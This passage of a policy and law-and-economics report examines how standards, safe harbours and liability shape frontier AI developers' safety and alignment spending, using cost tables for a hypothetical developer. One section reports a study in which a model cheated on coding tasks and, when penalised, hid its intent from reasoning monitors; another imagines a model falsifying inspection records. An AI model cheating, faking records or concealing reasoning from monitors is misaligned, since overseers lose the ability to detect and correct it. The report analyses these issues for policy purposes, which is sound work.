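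Like the carmakers in *Moseley* and *Flax*, Riegel lost the usual protection against punitive damages because of what it knew. A frontier developer's internal messages could be just as damaging, because the people who build a model often understand the limits of its tests better than a standards committee does.

The federal government had issued a stricter standard for young children's nightwear in 1971, nine years before the court's decision. It required fabric to stop burning soon after the tester removed the flame. Many manufacturers met this requirement by treating their fabric with a chemical called Tris, until the CPSC banned Tris-treated children's clothing in 1977 because of evidence that Tris could cause cancer. The new standard was a much better test of flammability than the old one, but it included no test of whether the treatment was safe to wear.

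### Doctors and the national standard of care

These lawsuits show what happened to particular companies, but not how a legal standard affects a whole industry. The strongest measured evidence that practice moves towards a legal standard based on customary practice comes from medicine. Many American states once compared a doctor accused of malpractice with other doctors in the same area, but switched to a national standard at different times over several decades. Michael Frakes, an economist and law professor, studied the effect of the switch in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (*American Economic Review*, 2013).

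Frakes used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to measure how far each state's rates of caesarean delivery and several other procedures were from the national average. He then compared how these gaps changed in states that switched with how they changed over the same years in states that did not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all states equally, such as a new surgical technique, but not the effect of anything else that happened only in the switching states at about the time they switched.

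The gap between state and national rates shrank by 30% to 50% after a state adopted the national standard. For example, if the caesarean rate were 20% nationally and 12% in one state, the state's rate would rise to between 14.4% and 16%. That is a large response to a change that affected only which doctors a court would use for comparison.

Frakes found no change in patients' health when doctors moved closer to the national average, which was not necessarily better than their earlier practice. This suggests that a legal test based on industry custom could make AI developers' safety work more alike without making their models safer.

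A lagging standard might also lead careful developers to take less care. A follow-up study by Frakes and Anupam Jena, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), gives some reassurance. They found signs that quality improved where the new legal standard was stricter than the old one. Where it was less strict, they found no evidence that quality fell, which suggests that good doctors did not lower their level of care just because the law allowed it.

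Frontier developers might respond differently from doctors, who have licences to protect and usually gain no competitive advantage by skipping a precaution. A developer that drops a slow test can release its model sooner. The medical studies also compare one set of customs with another and do not test the effect of a written standard that gives a company immunity. They provide stronger evidence that a demanding standard raises weak practice than that an undemanding one lowers good practice.

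### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI most resembles the table-saw industry in its small number of companies. SawStop alleged in its complaint that the defendants held 85% of the saw market, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. With so few companies, each can see that adopting a new test will give plaintiffs evidence against the others. Nobody has shown that frontier developers have agreed to hold back a safety measure, but they could notice this incentive without an agreement. They can catch up more easily than the saw manufacturers could, because researchers publish many safety tests that any company can use without paying for a patent.

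Harm from AI will often be harder to see. Osorio knew at once which saw had injured him. Snyder learned of his infection three years after his operation, and only because blood banks had traced earlier donations. The false inspection record in the valve accident was discovered because a valve failed, but a similar record elsewhere might never cause an accident or be noticed. The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. If companies do not report such failures, courts and committees cannot tell that a standard has fallen behind.

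AI practice also changes much faster than saw design. A rule based on the 1999 brake would still prevent the same injuries today, so even a very late standard would have been useful. The blood banks had only about two years between the first serious warnings and a direct test for HIV, and the first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act took longer than that. The courts were slower still, with the main appeal rulings coming six years after Osorio's injury, nine after Quintana's transfusion, eleven after the fire that burned Gryc and twelve after Snyder's operation. At that pace, a ruling on an AI accident in March 2028 would come between 2034 and 2040, long after the developer had retired the model.

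Frontier AI differs from saws most in its possible losses. Saw injuries happen one at a time and in similar numbers each year, so a manufacturer can insure against them. A fault in a frontier model can reach every customer on the same day, as contaminated plasma did when manufacturers pooled thousands of donations into one batch. The worst accidents could cost more than the developer is worth. Even victims who won in court would then receive only part of what they were owed, and the developer would have had less reason to prevent the accident than the size of the harm warranted.

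## How does a weak standard change what a developer spends on safety?

The rough calculation for table saws, which compared the price of a brake with the injuries it would prevent, is a simple version of the model economists use for accidents. In that model, a company decides how much to spend on safety, and spending more makes an accident less likely. The best amount for society is the one that minimizes the total of safety spending and expected harm. But the company considers only the costs it will pay itself, and liability law largely determines how much of the harm it must pay for.

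### The model

A developer spends *x* on safety, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *H*. The best level of spending minimizes *x* + *p(x)H*.

Kestrin's valve accident injured one person. Suppose instead that the same fault could corrupt maintenance records at hundreds of plants on the same day and cause $20 billion of harm. Kestrin can spend nothing, $50 million, $150 million or $400 million to prevent this. The probabilities in the table are invented.

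| Safety spending ($ million) | Probability of an accident | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2% | 400 | 450 |
| 150 | 0.8% | 160 | 310 |
| 400 | 0.5% | 100 | 500 |

The first $50 million of safety spending prevents $600 million of expected harm, and the next $100 million prevents another $240 million. The last $250 million prevents only $60 million, so the best level of spending is $150 million. That leaves a 0.8% chance of disaster. Anyone who thinks no dollar value can be put on some disasters will reject this reasoning.

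In the model, Kestrin knows these probabilities and is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $1. We also assume that nobody else can prevent the accident, that damages cover the harm in full, and that Kestrin suffers no other losses from an accident, such as losing customers. Most of these assumptions are partly false for frontier AI, and relaxing them changes some of the results.

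If a lagging standard requires only the $50 million of precautions, a developer that spends nothing violates the standard and is certain to lose in court after an accident.

### Safe harbour or evidence?

Under a full safe harbour, Kestrin spends only $50 million on safety, and potential victims bear all of the remaining $400 million of expected harm. Spending another $100 million would reduce that harm by $240 million, but Kestrin would gain nothing from it. The total cost to society is therefore $140 million higher than it need be.

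If compliance is only evidence, Kestrin has to estimate its chance of losing in court. Suppose that, under negligence law, spending $150 million counts as due care and frees Kestrin from liability. If it spends $50 million, it has a chance *q* of having to pay if an accident happens, so its expected cost in millions is 50 + 400*q*. That is more than 150 when *q* exceeds 25%, and Kestrin then spends the full $150 million.

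A 25% chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because *q* is the chance that the victims trace the harm to Kestrin's model, sue, find out about the better precautions and persuade a jury. If they have a 50% chance of tracing the harm and a 40% chance of winning after that, *q* is 20% and Kestrin stops spending at $50 million.

A certificate can therefore greatly reduce safety spending without giving immunity. Kestrin spends $100 million less if showing the certificate to jurors cuts *q* from 30% to 20%, but its spending doesn't change if *q* falls from 90% to 40%. A rebuttable presumption also works by lowering *q*.

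The 25% figure is the cost of the extra precautions divided by the expected harm without them. If a new test reduced risk by the same amount for $10 million, Kestrin would run it as soon as *q* passed 2.5%. The radios in *The T. J. Hooper* and the missing test for false maintenance records are both cheap precautions like this. Ordinary negligence law gives a developer enough reason to take them even if victims seldom win, but a full safe harbour removes that reason however cheap the precaution is. Expensive work with uncertain results, including much alignment research, pays for itself only if the chance of liability is far higher.

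### Why lawmakers might set a low standard on purpose

A standard that requires too little is not necessarily a mistake. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), companies differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator cannot tell them apart and has to set one standard for all of them. Each company knows its own risk, but it may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the damages. Neither regulation nor liability alone produces the right level of care, and using both is generally better.

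When companies face both regulation and liability, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the more dangerous companies will exceed it to reduce their liability. The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires companies to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and have a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and nearly all of them spend more than that. If they have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability adds nothing and the best standard is again $86.12.

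If a legislature turned the $70 standard into a safe harbour, it would keep the low standard but remove the liability that justified setting it so low. Shavell considers the general rule that compliance brings no immunity broadly consistent with his theory. The theory fits consensus standards imperfectly, because it assumes a regulator that sets a compulsory standard and tries to minimise society's costs. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and the companies on a standards committee have their own costs to consider. Both differences make immunity for meeting a consensus standard riskier.

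### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose Kestrin can pay at most $4 billion. If it spends $50 million on safety and is certain to lose in court, its expected cost is $50 million plus 2% of $4 billion, or $130 million. That is less than the $150 million that due care would cost, so Kestrin stops at $50 million whatever the value of *q*. It won't cut its spending to zero, because its expected cost would then be 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million.

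The next table gives Kestrin's expected cost in each case. It chooses the lowest figure in the column.

| Safety spending ($ million) | Full safe harbour | Evidence only, *q* = 20% | Evidence only, *q* = 40% | Certain to lose at 50, but can pay only $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 50 | **50** | **130** | 210 | **130** |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | **150** | 150 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

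A risk-neutral company treats a 20% chance of paying $20 billion the same as a certain payment of $4 billion. Kestrin spends $150 million only if *q* times the most it can pay exceeds $5 billion.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general result that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets, so a company with very few assets takes no care at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company also has less reason to insure itself, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the two possible remedies named in its title.

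Shavell also found that limited assets weaken the incentive to spend on safety less under negligence than under strict liability. Due care frees a company from liability under negligence, but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. Under strict liability, Kestrin would spend $150 million only if it could pay more than about $8.3 billion in damages. Under negligence, the threshold is $5 billion if Kestrin is certain to be found negligent when it spends only $50 million.

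Under a negligence rule, though, a developer that takes due care ignores the $160 million of expected harm that remains. If the model's release were worth $200 million in total and Kestrin collected all of it, Kestrin would gain $50 million by releasing it, while society would lose $110 million.

Even a much richer developer can have this problem if the possible harm is large enough. If the probabilities stay the same but the harm rises to $200 billion and Kestrin can pay up to $20 billion, the best level of safety spending for society is $400 million. Kestrin would spend only $150 million even if it were certain to lose in court, because its expected cost at that level is $310 million, less than the $400 million cost of due care.

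#### Competition

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists other reasons why a frontier developer may take too little care, including a race for market share and the fact that competitors can easily benefit from safety research they did not pay for. Trout has an interest in the subject, since he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for an insurance mandate, but both points are standard economic arguments.

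Now suppose Kestrin is in a race, and the extra $100 million of safety work also delays its release, so that $200 million of its profit goes to a competitor. Kestrin will now do the work only if *q* exceeds 75%. The best level of safety spending for society is still $150 million, because the profit has only moved from one company to another.

### When nobody knows what the law requires

The example so far assumes Kestrin knows that $150 million counts as due care. In practice, the courts would decide that after the accident, and they might find even $150 million too little. If Kestrin thinks it has a 30% chance of losing at that level, the extra spending is a less reliable way to avoid liability, so *q* at $50 million must exceed 37%, up from 25%, to justify spending $150 million.

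Uncertainty about a legal standard can also lead a company to take more precautions. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) examines how uncertainty affects compliance, and its formal companion, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), separates two effects. A company that may escape liability has less reason to be careful. But each additional precaution also improves its chance of escaping liability for the accidents that still happen, and that can be worth more to the company than the precaution is worth to society.

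The second effect appears if Kestrin can also spend $200 million to lower the probability of an accident to 0.7%. If its chance of losing in court is 80% when it spends $50 million, 40% at $150 million and zero at $200 million, its expected costs are $370 million, $214 million and $200 million. Kestrin therefore spends $200 million, and the total cost to society is $340 million, which is $30 million more than at the best level.

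Calfee and Craswell show that a company can overspend on safety even if courts are as likely to demand too little care as too much. Overspending is even more likely if the company is risk-averse, meaning it would pay extra to avoid a gamble.

The result depends on how courts calculate damages. Some of the accidents that happen when Kestrin spends $50 million would have happened even with due care. If courts can identify those accidents and exclude them from damages, Kestrin's expected damages at $50 million fall from 400*q* to 240*q*. Kestrin then needs *q* to exceed about 42%. Calfee and Craswell find that under this rule, uncertainty can cause too little care but never too much. Victims in negligence cases normally have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury, so underspending is probably the greater danger when courts can judge this accurately.

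Developers may want standards because they reduce uncertainty, which is a more innocent motive than the search for protection that Hurwitz and Lu suspect. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that we should not be surprised when large, well-advised corporations accept less favourable rules if they are clearer. If so, some developers might accept a demanding standard as long as it specified exactly what they had to do.

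### The cost of doing something new

Liability can also discourage a better method just because it is unfamiliar. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts penalise innovators by using custom as their benchmark. They imagine a doctor, Jane, who invents a way to stabilise the heads of crash victims. Her method permanently injures 2% of patients, compared with 5% under the customary treatment, and costs the same. Doctors who use the customary treatment may defeat every claim, while those who use Jane's have to compensate every patient it injures, so Jane may decide not to pursue her method.

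A safe harbour tied to a written standard would have the same effect on Kestrin. Suppose Kestrin invents a method that costs $50 million and lowers the probability of an accident to 0.8%, but does not follow the standard. Using it would cut society's total cost from $450 million to $210 million. Kestrin would still keep the old method, because it faces no liability now and would face some if it switched.

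The new method causes 60% fewer accidents, so if compliance is only evidence, Kestrin switches unless jurors are more than two and a half times as likely to find it liable for using the new method. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that large improvements will usually be adopted despite the tax.

They also accept that custom makes court decisions more predictable and protects defendants from jurors' biases. But they argue that these benefits can never exceed the total value of injury lawsuits, while the value of innovation is virtually limitless. This comparison is weaker than it appears because it should count only the innovation that custom prevents, which they don't measure.

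The argument is weaker for precautions that a company can add to its existing ones. Kestrin could run its competitors' test for false maintenance records and still meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001. The tax applies mainly when a developer has to abandon the approved method to use a better one, or cannot afford both.

### Models with more than one company

Most recent economic models of AI safety include a second company, which adapts the developer's AI system or puts it to work.

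Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. Each can improve the model's safety, and they share the revenue. A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

Suppose, in Laufer and colleagues' model, that each unit of safety earns 2 units of revenue, split equally between the developer and the specialist, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, for a total of 1. If regulation requires the specialist to deliver a product with total safety of at least 0.9, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist will have to supply all 0.9 and still makes a small profit by doing so. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9, while the developer's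 profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues also find that well-placed minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several specialists who compete with one another and bargain with the developer over fees. He finds that a safety minimum for either the specialists or the developer raises safety spending, rather than backfiring as in Laufer and colleagues' model. He attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. He also finds that the developer may spend too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits of its safety work. Very strict minimums reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so his results apply more to everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, than to a $20 billion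 accident.

In both models, the standard is a minimum, and a developer who meets it can still be held liable. Neither model supports the idea that a safe harbour would raise safety spending.

Customers can sometimes catch a model's mistakes, as the chemical plant could have done by checking the valve. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the user should pay for mistakes that nobody catches. In their analysis, liability motivates the developer to make the model more accurate, so making the user liable is better only when the user's checking is essential. Once models are accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, liability should fall on the developer. As models improve, a safe harbour would therefore shield developers from liability they should bear.

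Developers can also influence *q* directly. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), the best liability rule for an AI system that acts as a doctor depends on what courts can learn from its records. A safe harbour is best under some conditions, and strict liability or negligence under others. But the developer designs those records, and may do so with future lawsuits in mind. Kestrin could lower its *q* by keeping logs that make the cause of an accident hard to establish.

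Liability can also be too high. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank that gets early access to an AI system so that it can repair its software before an attacker uses the same system. Full liability can make the bank spend more on defence than the reduction in harm is worth, partly because the attacker hurries when it expects repairs. The liability in this model drives the bank's effort, so the result does not support protecting the developer.

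### When a weak standard helps

The case against a lagging safe harbour assumes that Kestrin would otherwise have spent more than the standard requires. Some companies would have spent less, perhaps because they underestimate the danger or don't expect anyone to sue. Raising such a company's safety spending from zero to $50 million saves society $550 million, while letting a careful company cut its spending from $150 million to $50 million costs society $140 million. A safe harbour that did both would lower the total cost if more than about a fifth of developers were careless.

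Immunity appeals least to companies that don't worry about lawsuits. A company that could pay only $500 million would expect to lose $25 million by doing nothing, so it would not spend $50 million to become immune. In this model, the safe harbour leads a company to comply only if it can pay between $1 billion and about $1.7 billion and would otherwise be certain to lose in court even after complying. Companies able to pay less would ignore the safe harbour, and those able to pay more would meet the standard without it. A compulsory minimum would make all the careless companies spend more, and liability above the minimum would keep the careful ones spending $150 million.

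A clear standard can also help by showing companies what to do. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell assumes the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. Regulation then works better than liability if companies badly underestimate the danger, because they cannot respond to a risk they don't see. A small developer that has never heard of false maintenance records could learn about them from a standard, even without any promise of immunity.

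When a company overspends on safety because it fears bankruptcy, the effect of a safe harbour depends on how much it overspends. Suppose Kestrin's managers fear bankruptcy so much that they spend $400 million. A safe harbour at $150 million would save society $190 million, and even one at $50 million would save $50 million. But if fear had raised spending only to $200 million, a safe harbour at $50 million would add $110 million to society's costs.

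The result therefore depends on how much we assume the developer would spend if compliance gave it no immunity. A safe harbour moves spending towards the level the standard requires, which is an increase for some companies and a cut for others. Most leading frontier developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001. If they keep to the code, immunity for meeting ISO/IEC 42001 would mostly lower their spending.

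How far safety spending would fall depends on what else the developer stands to lose. Frakes and Jena found that good doctors did not become less careful under less demanding legal standards, and a developer might avoid cutting its spending to protect its reputation. Kestrin would spend $150 million even under a full safe harbour if an accident would cost it more than about $8.3 billion in lost business. But Trout finds that companies face the least market discipline when a catastrophic accident harms people who, like the technician, are not their customers.

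## How do standards and liability affect alignment work at frontier developers?

Standards and liability law are much better suited to precautions that already exist than to research into new ones. The precautions in Kestrin's cost calculation had known prices and effects, but alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, usually has neither. Kestrin can buy a test that detects false maintenance records, but if nobody yet knows why its model falsifies them, it can only pay people to find out.

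### Why research fits badly into a standard

A standard has to require something a company can do and an auditor can check. A committee can tell developers to run a test or keep a record, but it can't tell them to discover how to stop models from deceiving people. It could require them to use a fixed share of their computing power for alignment research. Each developer would then decide what to count, and could include alignment work that is also ordinary product development, such as training a model to follow instructions.

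Management-system standards avoid this problem by giving credit for good organisation. When Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it listed measures including information for users and clear roles and oversight. It mentioned its safety research separately, as existing work that the certificate built on. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for reviewing its research, but not that the research is good. Developers with 3 and 300 alignment researchers could hold the same certificate.

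Competitors also benefit from research they did not pay for. Suppose five developers each face $400 million of expected harm from the same fault and are fully liable for it. A $100 million research project has a one-in-five chance of finding a fix that would cut each developer's expected harm to $160 million. The project would save each developer $48 million on average, so none of them will fund it alone, although together they would save $240 million. Full liability does not solve this because each developer pays only for its own accidents and gains nothing from preventing anyone else's.

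Publishing a fix also creates legal risk. Injured people can then argue that every developer should have used it, including the one that found it. But a company that already uses the fix may welcome that argument, because its competitors will have to match its spending.

Negligence is harder to prove against a developer that cuts its research budget than against one that skips a test. An injured person must prove that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that if the developer skipped a test, she has to show that running it would have led the developer to hold the model back or add a safeguard. Courts often relax this burden when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if conduct is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident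 more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the conduct caused it. An injured person could use this reasoning when a developer skipped a test, but could hardly use it when a developer cut its research budget, because nobody knows what the research would have found.

Two legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers failures that nobody knows how to prevent. Gabriel Weil argues that it can't, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out, so he favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that releasing a model despite a serious unsolved risk can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

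If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence law gives developers a reason to fund research, since solving a problem lets them release a model with less legal risk. If Weil is right, a developer is not liable for a failure it hasn't learned to prevent, and learning how only adds to its legal duties.

### How quickly good practice changes

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of the reasoning a model writes out while it works on a problem. When the model cheated on programming tasks, its written reasoning often revealed the plan. After the researchers penalised such remarks in training, the model learned to hide its intent there and kept cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

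The result shows how a premature performance standard for alignment could go badly wrong. Under a standard that limited how often a model's reasoning could mention cheating, the penalty would have improved the model's score.

Kestrin's model took a shortcut by recording a valve inspection that nobody had done. Its written reasoning might have mentioned this, and a monitor reading it could have raised an alarm. If Kestrin had penalised such remarks in training, the monitor might have found nothing. Could the technician then argue that a careful developer would not have applied the penalty?

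A recommendation from one company's researchers does not establish an industry custom. But the precaution is clearly feasible, because a developer mostly has to leave something out of training and check that it has done so. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a court can require a cheap precaution even if few companies take it, and after March 2025 Kestrin could not easily claim that nobody had warned it. Kestrin would answer that the evidence comes from experiments on a different model. It would be harder for the technician to prove that, without the penalty, Kestrin's model would have written something that a monitor could catch.

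Monitors can also examine a model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that activity means, and a monitor built on their methods might catch a false record even if the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it. Suppose a competitor published a description of such a monitor and warned that it was not yet reliable.

Both sides could quote the description, the technician to show that such monitors are feasible and Kestrin to show that they are unreliable. A US court would probably not find Kestrin negligent just for lacking such a monitor, since a reasonable developer does not have to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. The description might do more harm to a development-risk defence in Europe, because that defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a published description of a working monitor would help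 to show that someone could.

Neither committees nor courts can respond quickly to new findings. If the Commission had requested a standard on training penalties when the OpenAI study appeared, and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would take effect in August 2028. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that court rulings will also come too late to tell companies what reasonable care should be. This objection is fair for rulings on a particular technique but weaker for general lessons, since lawyers still rely on *The T. J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that sailed without working radios almost a century ago.

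### Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best form of liability for frontier AI, but he thinks any form will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Testing creates records that can help prove a model caused an injury. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. The developer can use the same records as evidence of care, but it cannot know in advance which use a jury will find more persuasive.

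Makers of chemicals and cars have a similar reason to avoid testing, but regulators often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan believes AI developers face no comparable pressure. He also thinks their silence would do more damage, because they employ so many of the leading experts and because some of the most serious risks, such as systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood.

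He thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because a developer would have to pay whenever its model caused harm, making evidence of causation even more costly to it. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it did, anyone could run the model without the developer logging their activity, and victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. The developer therefore has a legal reason to choose the riskier form of release under either strict liability or negligence, though a court applying negligence law could at least hold that choice against it.

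Ramakrishnan has less faith in liability than he did in 2024, when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. Because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge, he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to let independent parties check that they do.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. It cites a nuclear security study that consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that good governance records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. It also cites aviation, where software makers must document their work in detail. But nuclear and aviation regulators can demand records even if a company's lawyers would rather not provide them, so the comparison supports compulsory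 documentation more than it supports expecting developers to volunteer it. The paper also describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where companies met formal safety procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

Deliberate ignorance also has legal risks. Kestrin can still be negligent for skipping a test that careful competitors ran. If a manager had told engineers not to run it because plaintiffs' lawyers might obtain the results, a jury could conclude from that message that Kestrin was recklessly indifferent to safety, which can justify punitive damages.

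Ramakrishnan also proposes a rule that would give developers less reason to avoid learning about their models' risks. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or violated a clear safety expectation, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof of what the developer had done wrong. The developer would then want records of careful testing to defend itself.

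These risks matter most when somebody has already described the failure, because a court can see that Kestrin avoided a published test. The court can't easily tell that Kestrin never funded an open-ended study of whether its models conceal what they are doing, since there is no settled practice for what such a study should include. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest for exploratory alignment research, where a developer can stay ignorant without visibly avoiding anything.

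### Can disclosure duties and outside assessors help?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so Ramakrishnan's claim that AI developers face no pressure from regulators is too strong for companies that sell in Europe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but a duty to publish does little to expose unknown risks, because a developer that has not looked for a risk has nothing to report.

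Critics also doubt that anyone will check what developers publish. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will therefore depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November. They describe the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify developers' claims. They expect this to produce evidence for later policy. They say that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be, and that it needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. They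 disagree with ARI less than it first appears, because both think that verification needs more work.

Outside assessors could reduce a developer's control over what it learns. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing indicates that the company will accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do so. These evaluators are outsiders who assess the company's work from inside. How much they achieve will depend on what they can see and whether the company can edit or delay their reports.

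An assessor inside the company can find a fault that managers would rather not know about, and its report could later help a plaintiff. Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators anyway, so fear of lawsuits can't be its only consideration. Political pressure may have played a part. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

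One of those pitfalls is evaluators' lack of independence. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading evaluators and make up much of their staff. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these people still hold shares in the developers. Evaluators also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, so they have a reason not to offend them. Injured people who sue will need expert witnesses from the same small group. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how small the group is.

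### Safety frameworks in court

A published safety framework, or a claim about testing, can help either side in a lawsuit. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over conversations he had with its chatbot. According to Ramakrishnan's account of the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day. The estate alleges that this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that the chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time to look for faults.

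In its formal answer, OpenAI relies on the same testing, saying that it carried out "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and that its published safety scorecard shows GPT-4o passed. If the case reaches a jury, OpenAI's records will matter more than the scorecard because they can show whether the company cut its planned tests short.

An internal safety body can also create evidence against a partner company. In another suit, the plaintiff alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a safety board it shared with OpenAI, while knowing that OpenAI had shortened the tests.

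US courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what care requires, not as the legal standard. Still, if a developer promises a test and skips it, a plaintiff can easily contrast the promise with what the developer did, so the developer's lawyers may prefer a framework with few specific promises. But lawyers can also help the safety team. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, a general counsel can tell executives that meeting or exceeding best practice offers some protection against a ruinous judgment. That argument would not work under strict liability.

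### When a few companies set the custom

Publishing a safety framework is already close to an industry custom. In SB 53, the California legislature finds that the major developers have voluntarily made it "an industry best practice", although their reporting is not always consistent or sufficient (the passage is reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of safety rules and cases). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among regulators on the same approach.

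Developers agree much less on what a framework should require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, in how often developers evaluate models, and in what happens when a model is too dangerous. Some commit the developer to deleting the model's weights, others only to pausing development. Several developers added sections on misalignment to their frameworks in 2025. The technician could show that a careful developer has a framework, but she would struggle to show that custom requires any particular alignment test.

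*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that comparing developers' safety frameworks shows which practices are feasible, because at least one developer has adopted them, and identifies specific gaps at each of the others. A gap that all developers share may mean that the technical methods are not ready, or that every developer has neglected the problem. A court would need independent experts to tell the difference.

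One decision can change what counts as normal when there are so few companies. If five developers run a safety test and one drops it, a plaintiff can still point to the other four. If two more drop it, most of the industry no longer runs the test, although nobody has learned anything new about its value. A rule that deferred to custom would let those three companies lower the standard for everyone.

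#### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic warns in the revised policy that future safety measures may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. The policy also introduces risk reports every three to six months and allows for outside review. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October filing takes the same position, that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

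Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because if one developer pauses and its competitors do not, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from less careful companies. Critics reply that Anthropic's actions contradict its warnings. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

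The critics' case is stronger if a pause commitment influences other developers. While Anthropic's promise stood, anyone injured by a competitor's model could argue that at least one leading company considered a pause feasible and sometimes necessary. They can still cite the old text, but the competitor can now answer that Anthropic itself abandoned it. Dropping a promise also removes the legal risk of breaking it. However, Anthropic's published reason was the need for collective action, and nothing in it suggests that fear of liability drove the decision.

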